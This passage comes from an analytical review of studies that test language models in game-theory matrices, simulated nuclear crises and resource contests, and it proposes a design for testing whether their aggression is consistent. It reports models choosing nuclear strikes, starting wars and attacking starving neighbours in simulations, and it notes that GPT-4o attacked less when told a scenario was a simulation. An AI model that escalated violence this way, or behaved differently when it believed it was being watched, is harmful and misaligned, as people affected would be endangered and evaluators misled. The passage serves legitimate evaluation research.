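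Accidents account for some of the rise in GPT-5.2's median from 175 to 900. The peaks Payne gives for each scenario imply that its eight deadline results were 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1,000 and 1,000. Replacing the two accidental wars with the actions GPT-5.2 chose (950 and 725) lowers the deadline median to about 790, which is still far above 175.

GPT-5.2's reasoning in one scenario suggests why a deadline matters. Whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would win an entire mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike. The deadline made defeat final and left the rival no chance to retaliate. In a real dispute, the other side could still strike back the next day. Similarly, every game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* ended in war when the models knew which period would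 be the last.

However, Payne points out that he didn't vary deadlines separately from scenarios, so he can't fully isolate the effect of deadlines. The open-ended games were about either a shift in global power or keeping allies, and their briefings didn't mention nuclear weapons. Three of the four briefings for games with deadlines mentioned them, and one of those three said that all options must be considered.

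The mineral scenario is the only one with a deadline that doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games there, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended scenarios and 725 to 1,000 in the other deadline scenarios. This suggests that the deadline made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but that the nuclear briefings account for some of the highest peaks.

The timing of the all-out wars also suggests that the briefings led to them. Two of the three happened on turns 4 and 5 of the first-strike scenario, which had a 15-turn limit. Only the third, on turn 19 of 20, came close to a deadline.

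Payne thinks the deadlines were the main cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. He also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate. That is the right kind of comparison, but he doesn't report escalation figures for those rounds.

A matrix game can include a deadline too. Affonso told the models that Chicken would last ten rounds, so readers could check his published data to see whether any of them played Hawk more often in the last round. A model whose Hawk rate jumped at the end might well show the kind of change Payne saw in GPT-5.2, even if its average Hawk rate was low.

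## Do the same models come out as most aggressive in all three settings?

No published study seems to have tested the same models in a matrix game, a crisis simulation and a resource contest. Comparing the three settings therefore means combining separate studies, which mostly tested different versions of the models. On that evidence, no model is consistently the most aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, made strategic nuclear threats more often than its rivals in Payne's crises, but never attacked its starving neighbour in Masumori and Ikegami's resource contest.

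### The tournaments behind Payne's "striking parallels"

The closest thing to a positive result is Payne's claim that his three models behaved much like their predecessors had in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) contains the evidence on those predecessors. In seven tournaments, language models played repeated games against each other and against simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. After each of a tournament's five phases, strategies gained or lost copies according to their scores. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and wrote a short explanation for each.

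Instead of fixing the number of rounds, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave each match a constant chance of ending after every round. This chance determines whether cooperation makes sense. The payoffs are the usual 3 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If δ is the chance that another round follows, a player can expect to earn:

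- By always cooperating: 3/(1 − δ)
- By always defecting: 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating earns more than defecting if δ, the chance that another round follows, is above 0.5. When each round has a 25% chance of being the last, cooperating earns 12 points and defecting earns 8. When that chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns about 5.3.

The table shows how often each company's model cooperated. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and, in one tournament, Claude 3 Haiku.

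| Tournament | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| Newer models, 10%, random player added each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Newer models, 10%, mostly language models | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

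OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini ruthless, but in the tournament where matches were likely to end immediately, defecting scored the most points, so Gemini may just have been maximizing its score. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in that tournament than in any other, and its copies had died out by the third phase.

In the last tournament, all three models cooperated in over 92% of moves, but they differed more in how they responded to betrayal. After cooperating with a player that defected, Gemini cooperated again 9.1% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Claude 3 Haiku 62.6%.

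### Do the parallels hold for each company?

OpenAI's models fit Payne's claim only in crises without a deadline. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in those crises and lost all four games it played against other models, much as GPT-4o mini kept cooperating until it died out. But GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, whereas GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when the game was likely to end soon.

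Google's models did the opposite of OpenAI's, adapting to a short future in the tournaments but not in the crises. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when tournament matches were likely to end soon, but Gemini 3 Flash's average action in the crises was about the same with and without a deadline. The two situations aren't identical, because a match that ends at random has no known last round, unlike a crisis with a deadline. Still, if each company's models had a stable character, the results should have been more similar. The best evidence that Gemini was ruthless in the crises is that it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, but it did so in just one game.

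Claude is the worst fit for the claimed parallel between settings. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the tournaments, while Payne describes Claude Sonnet 4 as "a calculating hawk". The parallel also depends partly on a change in wording. Payne's later paper says the tournaments showed Claude to be "a flexible and sophisticated strategist", but the original paper calls Claude "the most forgiving reciprocator" and says Gemini was more flexible.

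If forgiveness is the measure, the order in the tournaments from most to least aggressive was Gemini, OpenAI, Claude. The crises produced four different orders, depending on the measure:

- Reaching the tactical nuclear level: Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2
- Making a strategic threat or going further: Claude, GPT-5.2, Gemini
- Reaching all-out war, including by accident: GPT-5.2, Gemini, Claude
- Average action under a deadline: GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini

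None of these measures ranks the models in the same order as the tournaments. Counting only deliberate all-out wars comes closest because it puts Gemini first, but the other two models tie at zero.

Even a perfect match between the tournament order and one of Payne's measures would have meant little, because those measures rank the three models in four of the six possible orders. A researcher who could choose the measure afterwards would have had a two in three chance of finding a perfect match even if the tournament order had been random.

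### GPT-5 attacks and Claude waits

A different Prisoner's Dilemma seems to reverse Payne's ranking. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, players could attack or do nothing. Across all four versions of the game, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 85.0% for Gemini, 75.0% for GPT-5 Mini and 32.5% for Sonnet. Most of Sonnet's wars came from the version with a known last period, in which every model always went to war. Without that version, the rates are 95% for GPT-5, 80% for Gemini, 67% for GPT-5 Mini and 10% for Sonnet.

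Without GPT-5 Mini, the models' order is the reverse of Payne's order for tactical nuclear use but the same as his order for all-out war. With three models, a perfect reversal is as likely by chance as a perfect match.

The models may not be comparable. GPT-5 predates the GPT-5.2 that Payne tested, and Chupilkin doesn't say which versions of Sonnet and Gemini he used.

GPT-5's wars also don't show a preference for fighting. In one explanation, it wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which in this game comes from doing nothing while the rival attacks. In Chicken, a model trying to avoid the worst payoff would swerve. Cobben and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 are consistent with this. On their scale, where higher scores generally mean more peaceful play, it scored 0.59 in Prisoner's Dilemma stories and 0.91 in Chicken stories.

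### Models that appear in more than one setting

Payne tested only two of the models that Cobben and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tie at 0.91 in Chicken, but Gemini scores only 0.18 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Chicken scores predicted escalation, the two models should have behaved similarly in Payne's crises.

By some measures, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were similarly aggressive. Gemini reached the tactical nuclear level in 11 of its 14 results and GPT-5.2 in nine, while GPT-5.2 made strategic threats in five and Gemini in four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In games without a deadline, though, Gemini's average action was more than twice as high on Payne's scale as GPT-5.2's, and their Chicken scores did not predict this difference.

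High Chicken scores may also reflect fear of a crash more than a settled preference for peace. Cobben and colleagues gave six models versions of the stories in which the players could exchange messages or sign contracts. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. The share of Chicken games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. A model that swerves when it is unsure what its rival will do could still attack in a crisis where the rival seems about to back down.

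The table below lists models that appear under the same name in at least two settings. The Chicken and Prisoner's Dilemma scores are from GT-HarmBench, and the tactical nuclear figures are from Payne's simulated crises. The other crisis results are from Jensen and colleagues' benchmark (nuclear options), Touchent's game (launches) and Lamparth and colleagues' wargame (firing on ships). In the last column, the fishing results are from Rehm's groups with plentiful fish and no laws, the attacks on starving neighbours are from Masumori and Ikegami, and the king games are from Borah.

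| Model | Matrix game | Crisis simulation | Resource contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Chicken 0.91, Prisoner's Dilemma 0.59 | Tactical nuclear level in 64% of results | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Chicken 0.91, Prisoner's Dilemma 0.18 | Tactical nuclear level in 79% of results | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | Tactical nuclear level in 86% of results | Never attacked a starving neighbour |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chicken 0.90, Prisoner's Dilemma 0.75 | Nuclear option in 9.9% of answers | 60% of fishing groups lasted without starvation |
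| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 39.8% of the time in Affonso's games | Launched in 17% of English runs | No fishing group lasted without starvation |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Chicken 0.87, Prisoner's Dilemma 0.08 | Nuclear option in 20.3% of answers | – |
| GPT-4o | Chicken 0.88, Prisoner's Dilemma 0.79 | Less likely than GPT-3.5 to fire on ships | Preserved the pool as king, but attacked a starving neighbour in 83% of trials |
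| GPT-5 | War in 95% of Chupilkin's baseline games | – | Pool collapsed in every king game |

Results in the same column are comparable only when they come from the same test. Missing results also can't be replaced with those of similarly named models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are different models, and the resource contests tested GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, not GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

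The best evidence for a consistent ranking comes from DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cobben and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues both tested. DeepSeek cooperated least in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chose nuclear options most often, Claude cooperated most and chose them least often, and GPT-5.2 was in between on both (its nuclear rate was 15.1%). The versions were the same in both studies, unlike those in Payne's comparison, but with only three models the match is still weak evidence. The three models' Chicken scores are too close together to rank them reliably.

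Claude Haiku 4.5 is a clear exception. In Affonso's games it cooperated much less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both about 70% of the time), partly because its opponents were less cooperative. Yet in Touchent's English game Haiku launched nuclear weapons in 17% of runs, compared with 30% for Opus and 77% for Sonnet. Across these three models and the two others in both studies, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rank correlation between how often a model defected and how often it launched is 0.2. Five models are too few to rule out a strong relationship, but these results show little sign of one.

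The resource contests don't settle the question either. GPT-5 often went to war in Chupilkin's game and failed to preserve the pool in Borah's king games. Both results could come from consistent aggression or from defensive play, since the agents under GPT-5's king also took more than their share, expecting him to take the rest.

### Does a shorter future make every model more aggressive?

Even if the models rank differently in each setting, the same change might make them all more aggressive. The change that has the most evidence across settings is a shorter or more clearly limited future. The table shows how each company's model responded:

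| Change | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack game: war rate, unknown → known end | GPT-5: 95% → 100% | Gemini: 90% → 100% | Sonnet: 0% → 100% |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: defection rate, 10% → 75% chance of ending | GPT-4o mini: 12% → 4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 15% → 98% | – |
| Nuclear crises: average action, no deadline → deadline | GPT-5.2: 78 → 200 | Gemini 3 Flash: 183 → 180 | Claude Sonnet 4: 187 → 198 |

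In Chupilkin's attack game, all four models went to war more often, but GPT-5 and Gemini had little room to increase. GPT-5 went to war in one more game and Gemini in two more, out of 20 each. Sonnet provides the clearest evidence. GPT-5 Mini's war rate also rose, from 75% to 100%.

The effect is less consistent elsewhere. GPT-4o mini defected less when the future was short, and only GPT-5.2 changed much in Payne's crises.

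One possible explanation is that a deadline matters only if a model has been holding back for the sake of the future. Sonnet explained its restraint in the attack game as protecting "an ongoing stream" of peaceful periods, so a known end removed that reason. In Payne's crises, GPT-5.2 held back without a deadline, whereas Claude was already escalating and had less restraint to abandon.

GPT-4o mini doesn't fit this explanation. In one match, it noted that the game had a 75% chance of ending after any round, but still cooperated because doing so "could foster trust". It seems to have followed a general habit of being nice, without working out whether the game would last long enough for it to benefit from that trust.

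The timing of the aggression also differs. When Chupilkin's models knew the last period, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period and only one in the last. Some models reasoned backwards that the rival would attack at the end, so they should attack before then, and preferably at once. Half of Payne's games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline. A tester who looked only for a jump in aggression near the end would have missed most of the wars in the attack game.

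Part of the difference may come from the rules. A single attack ended Chupilkin's game, so a player who waited risked being attacked first and getting the worst outcome. Payne's models could usually survive an attack and respond on the next turn.

### Do models have a stable strategic character?

Affonso argues that models have "strategic personalities" that depend mostly on which company trained them. In his data, company predicted cooperation and trust better than a model's size, generation or ability to reason. The Claude results support his argument most strongly. The four larger Claude models he tested all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and Claude models mentioned "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as other companies' models.

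He also compared the wording of about 41,500 explanations, using a silhouette score that runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means a model's explanations resemble those of its own company's models more than those of another company's. Claude models averaged 0.48, but OpenAI's scored between −0.54 and −0.68, and the score for all companies together was 0.001. Without the Claude models, explanations from different companies were no further apart than explanations from the same company. This seems to be evidence of a Claude style rather than of company personalities in general. Because the analysis compares wording, it may partly measure how Claude writes rather than how it plays.

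Some differences between models persist when the rules change. In every version of Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 was at least as warlike as Gemini, Gemini as GPT-5 Mini, and GPT-5 Mini as Sonnet. A model's rank in one version of a game therefore seems to be a good guide to its rank in a slightly different version.

But the same model can behave very differently in two studies of similar games. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3% of the time in Affonso's games and 87% to 96% in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in Affonso's games and 77% to 93% in the tournaments, excluding the tournament where matches usually ended at once. Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play and averaged over ten different games, which may explain much of the difference.

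GPT-4o mini was the more cooperative of the two models in both studies, but the order reversed in the next generation. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6.3%. This is a serious problem for Payne's claim, which depends on a company's older and newer models having similar tendencies.

Even within one generation of models, a cooperation rate may not reflect a stable property of the model. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that a rate measured with one payoff table could instead result from the size of the payoffs and the wording. The language of the prompt can also matter more than the model. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Arabic prompts produced the largest share of play classified as always defecting, whether the model was Claude, Llama, Mistral or GPT-4o.

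If models do behave consistently across settings, they may be following the same rule for making choices rather than showing a fixed level of aggression. Google's recent models often behave as if they cooperate only when it benefits them. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected when matches were likely to end immediately, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games. Gemini 3 Flash usually defects in one-round Prisoner's Dilemma stories but mostly avoids crashes in Chicken, as a player following this rule would. The rule could also explain why a deadline hardly changed Gemini 3 Flash's average action in Payne's crises, because outbidding the rival gained territory on every turn.

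However, it is easy to find a rule like this after seeing the results, and Gemini 3 Flash showed little sign of careful calculation in the crises. It often acted differently from how it had said it would, and it won only four of its 12 games against the other models. A better test would be to change Payne's rules so that yielding to an aggressive rival earns a higher payoff than matching it. If Gemini follows the payoffs, it should back down much more often, whereas a model that is aggressive regardless of the payoffs should keep escalating.

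## How well do simple tests predict conduct elsewhere, and what would a direct test need?

No one has yet run the same models through a matrix game, a crisis simulation and a resource contest. Other simple tests are the best guide to what such a study would find, and their record isn't encouraging. People's behaviour in simple economic games has correlated with their behaviour outside the laboratory at only 0.14 on average. Language models' answers to questionnaires have predicted their behaviour fairly well in some comparisons and predicted the opposite of it in others.

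### What simple games predict about people

Economists use simple games to measure generosity, trust and cooperation, much as AI researchers use Hawk-Dove to measure aggression. For *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had 363 people in London play seven such games. In one, the dictator game, a player divides £10 with a stranger who has no say. On a later day, as each person left the laboratory, a research assistant asked them to carry some boxes, lend a phone or donate money.

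Only one of the 48 correlations between the games and these requests was statistically significant, and chance would produce about two. By contrast, most correlations between decisions in different games were significant, and six were above 0.4. A model's Hawk rate could match its behaviour in several other matrix games and still fail to predict what the model does in a crisis.

The study could easily have missed weak relationships. Each request went to between 44 and 73 people, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.23 to 0.30 to be significant. The 0.14 average comes from a meta-analysis of earlier work that Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) added when they published the study in a journal. A correlation of that size means that the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Of the correlations reported in the earlier work, 39.7% were significant.

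Simple games might predict conduct elsewhere better for language models than for people. People in these experiments usually make each decision only once, and a single choice is a noisy measure of a person's generosity. A tester can run the same game on a model hundreds of times and average the results, which can reduce how much noise hides the true relationship between choices in the game and conduct elsewhere.

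The game itself can also be improved. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, started with the dictator game and added features of a real donation one at a time. A few days later, participants walked through a university square where a woman with a bucket was collecting for charity. The table shows how well each version of the game predicted what they gave her. (The middle two figures follow from the changes that Wang and Navarro-Martinez report.)

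| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Share money with another participant | 0.21 |
| Share it with a charity instead | about 0.18 |
| Earn the money first | about 0.58 |
| Hand the money to a collector in person | 0.65 |

Having people earn the money accounted for nearly all of the difference. Replacing the other participant with a charity didn't help, though it seems like the obvious way to make the game more realistic. The last step added only 0.07, which could easily be chance even with about 100 people in each group.

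The improved game was also no better at predicting whether people would follow up an email about volunteering. The final version was almost a copy of the situation it was meant to predict, with a woman collecting coins for a similar charity. A version of Hawk-Dove that predicted nuclear escalation well might similarly predict little about behavior in a dispute between allies.

### What questionnaires predict about language models

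In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then compared 16 of them on everyday tasks. For sexism, they counted stereotyped words in reference letters the models wrote for men and women. For racism, they checked whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. For morality, they asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas.

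The rank correlations between questionnaire and task were negative or weakly positive. They were negative for sexism and racism, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worst on the task. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't. Hawk-Dove could have the same problem if a model avoids an option because it sounds violent.

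As with the economic games, scores on the questionnaires correlated more strongly with each other than with behaviour. Models that scored higher for racism tended to score higher for sexism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging average correlation of 0.25 between what 11 models said they would do and what they did. The tasks tested risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Without the implicit bias task, the average was 0.40. On that task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, since people sometimes show the same pattern, but a tester who didn't expect it would have wrongly taken a stronger stated intention as a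 sign of less stereotyping.

Jung and colleagues compared models with each other, so their results are evidence about predicting the order of models. Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself under 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire, so their results are evidence about predicting the direction in which a model changes. Self-ratings can predict those changes without predicting the order. Suppose model A rates its appetite for risk at 2 under a cautious prompt and 4 under a bold one, and scores 6 and 8 on a task where higher scores mean more risk-taking. Under the same prompts, model B rates itself at 6 and 8 but scores 2 and 4. Each model's self-ratings predict its own changes perfectly, but model B rates itself as bolder than model A and takes less risk on the task.

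Kocielnik and colleagues' main figures also come from questions and tasks in the same conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Being asked about a policy, such as playing cautiously, seems to have nudged models into following it. They repeated the experiment with separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
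| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation when the conversations were separate.

It also mattered how specific the questions were. Kocielnik and colleagues asked about specific intentions, such as how the model meant to play the card game it was about to play. Questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. Jung and colleagues' questionnaires were also broad relative to the tasks.

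Neither study measured aggression. Both also relied on models' statements about themselves or their opinions, whereas a Hawk rate measures choices, as the economic games do. The card game is probably the closest of these tasks to Hawk-Dove, because playing Hawk is also a gamble, and the card game's correlations were weak. On this evidence, a Hawk rate would probably predict escalation weakly at best, but this is very uncertain.

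### Adding one feature at a time

A direct test could follow Wang and Navarro-Martinez's approach by starting with Hawk-Dove and gradually turning it into a crisis simulation. Every model would play every version, with the same model versions, language, temperature and general instructions. Each game would start in a new conversation so that a model couldn't copy its earlier choices.

| Version | What the tester adds | What the tester records |
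|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: one choice with neutral labels | Hawk rate |
| 2 | A story about two rival states | Hawk rate |
| 3 | An announcement before the choice | Hawk rate after each kind of announcement |
| 4 | Five levels of force instead of two | Share of choices at each level |
| 5 | Several turns | Highest level, and replies to the rival's last move |
| 6 | Uncertainty about the rival's strength | How the level changes with the stated odds |
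| 7 | A top level that ends the game for good | Share of games that the model ends |

Replacing the five levels with a longer list of diplomatic and military actions would then produce something close to Payne's simulation.

The payoffs need care, because a new feature can accidentally turn Hawk-Dove into a different game. In version 4, for example, both players could choose a level from 0 to 4. The higher level wins a prize of 4, and equal levels split it. Both players also lose 1.25 points for each level of the lower choice. If players could choose only 0 or 4, this would be the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and a cost of 10. Two players at level 4 would get −3 each, and a player at level 4 would win the whole prize against a player at level 0.

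With all five levels, going above a rival at level 1, 2 or 3 earns 2.75, 1.5 or 0.25 points respectively, while dropping to 0 earns nothing. Players therefore have a reason to climb until a rival reaches level 4, when dropping to 0 is best. If matching a rival at level 4 earned more than dropping to 0, a model could escalate further in version 4 than in version 3 simply because the incentives had changed.

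Every model should also face the same opponents. The simplest choice is to script them, with some that always yield, some that always fight and some that copy the model's last move. In self-play, an aggressive model faces an aggressive opponent, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is starting fights or responding to them.

The tester would then calculate the rank correlation between the Hawk rate in version 1 and aggression in each later version. For example, if the correlation fell sharply in version 3, adding a one-line announcement to the original game might make that game a much better predictor.

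The order in which features are added could affect the results, as Wang and Navarro-Martinez acknowledge for their own study. For example, messages might matter only when players have several turns to use them. To check for order effects, a tester could also start with the full simulation and remove one feature at a time.

A direct test should also check whether the Hawk rate predicts escalation better than simpler measures do. One is to ask each model directly how far it would escalate in the crisis, since specific questions did better than general ones in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. Another is a single question about a crisis in the style of Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. If either predicts behavior in the simulation better than the Hawk rate does, there is little reason to use Hawk-Dove.

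### How many models and games?

With few models, only a very strong correlation is convincing. The second column of the table gives the smallest Spearman's rho that is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The third gives roughly how strong the true correlation must be for a study of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Number of models | Smallest significant rho | True rho needed for an 80% chance |
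|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

If the true correlation were 0.3, a study would need nearly 90 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. At 0.14, the average in the human studies, it would need about 400. Models from the same company often behave alike, so a study would probably need even more. A study of 15 models could show that a Hawk rate is an excellent predictor, but it couldn't tell a weak predictor from a useless one.

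With 15 models, it would also be hard to tell which feature weakens the prediction. If the correlation fell from 0.7 to 0.4 between two versions, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven, treating the two correlations as independent. Using the same models in both versions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but small drops would still be weak evidence.

Testing whether Hawk play and escalation shift in the same direction is easier, because it doesn't require dozens of models. A tester could run one model through both Hawk-Dove and the simulation under about 50 conditions, then check whether the conditions that raise its Hawk rate also make it escalate more. With 54 conditions, a correlation of about 0.27 would be statistically significant. The conditions should include changes known to matter, such as switching the prompt's language or adding a deadline,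 because changing only the random seed would produce mostly noise.

The simulation would use most of the resources. With 14 results per model in Payne's study, the differences between models in strategic threats had a reliability of about 0.5. By the formula for repeated tests given earlier, each model would need about 56 games to reach 0.8. For 15 models playing games as long as Payne's, that would require roughly 16 million words of reasoning. The tester should then check the reliability by randomly splitting each model's games into two halves and comparing how the models rank in each.

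The tester should also set the cut-off for "aggressive" in advance, for example at level 3, and still report the share of choices at every level.

### Option order, refusals and suspicion

Simple changes to the prompt can show whether a Hawk rate reflects aggression. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. In Hawk-Dove, a model that always picked the first option would have a Hawk rate of 100% if Hawk came first and 0% if it came second. The average of 50% would look like moderate aggression, even though the model was only picking the first option. Testers should therefore report the rate for each order as well as the average.

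Refusals are likely to become more common as the game becomes more violent. Suppose a model refuses to play in 60% of nuclear crises and launches an attack in half of the rest, or 20% of all crises. The 50% rate describes what the model does once it agrees to play, while the 20% rate is closer to the risk for someone who uses the model as it is. A tester should report both rates and never record a refusal as Dove.

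Jung and colleagues reduced refusals by adding strict instructions to answer. This makes the data more complete but may also push a model into choices it would otherwise avoid. If a simulation needs such instructions, the original Hawk-Dove game should include them too.

Models could also suspect a test more in some versions than in others, because a bare payoff table is obviously artificial, while a detailed crisis might pass for a real request. To measure the effect, the tester could tell the model in half of each version's games that the situation is a simulation. A similar statement made GPT-4o attack far less often in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment. If the statement had a large effect in the crisis but none in Hawk-Dove, differences in suspicion might explain part of any gap between the two.

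### Melting Pot as an intermediate step

DeepMind's collection of simulated worlds, Melting Pot, already does some of this work. In its game "Chicken in the matrix", agents move around a map collecting red resources, which stand for Hawk, and green ones, which stand for Dove. When one agent fires a beam at another, the game calculates both payoffs from what they have collected. Two pure Doves get 3 each, and two pure Hawks get nothing. When a pure Hawk meets a pure Dove, the Hawk gets 5 and the Dove gets 2. With these payoffs, the equilibrium Hawk rate is 50%.

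The game keeps the payoffs of Chicken, but agents commit to a strategy gradually, by collecting resources. Each starts with one red and one green, so an agent that collects five more reds has six reds out of seven resources and plays Hawk with a weight of 86%. It earns about 4.1 against an agent that has collected five greens, but only 0.9 against one that has also collected five reds. Agents can't see each other's inventories, so they have to watch what a rival picks up or learn from earlier encounters.

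Agapiou and colleagues also provide a set of scripted partners. Some always play Hawk, and some always play Dove. Others start peacefully but retaliate forever after one or two attacks. One plays Dove for a while and then switches to Hawk. Another starts aggressive but becomes cooperative if the agent fights back, so an agent that never plays Hawk does badly against it. Comparing results across partners would show whether a model attacks everyone, only those who yield, or only those who attack first.

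A language model would need a text description of the map and a way to move around it, and poor navigation could distort its score. An agent that collects nothing still has one red and one green resource, so the game treats it as playing Hawk half the time. Testers should first check that a model can reach a resource of a given colour, then score the resources it deliberately collects.

"Chicken in the matrix" doesn't include messages, unequal strength or permanent defeat, but the Territory games in the same collection do include permanent defeat. Players earn rewards by painting walls in their own colour, and two hits from a beam remove a player for the rest of the game. That player's walls then become free for others to claim. Unlike the starving agents in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, a player under attack can shoot back, so seizing territory carries a risk of injury, as playing Hawk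 does. Running the same language models through Chicken and Territory, which have similar controls and graphics, would test whether how often a model plays Hawk predicts how often it seizes resources.
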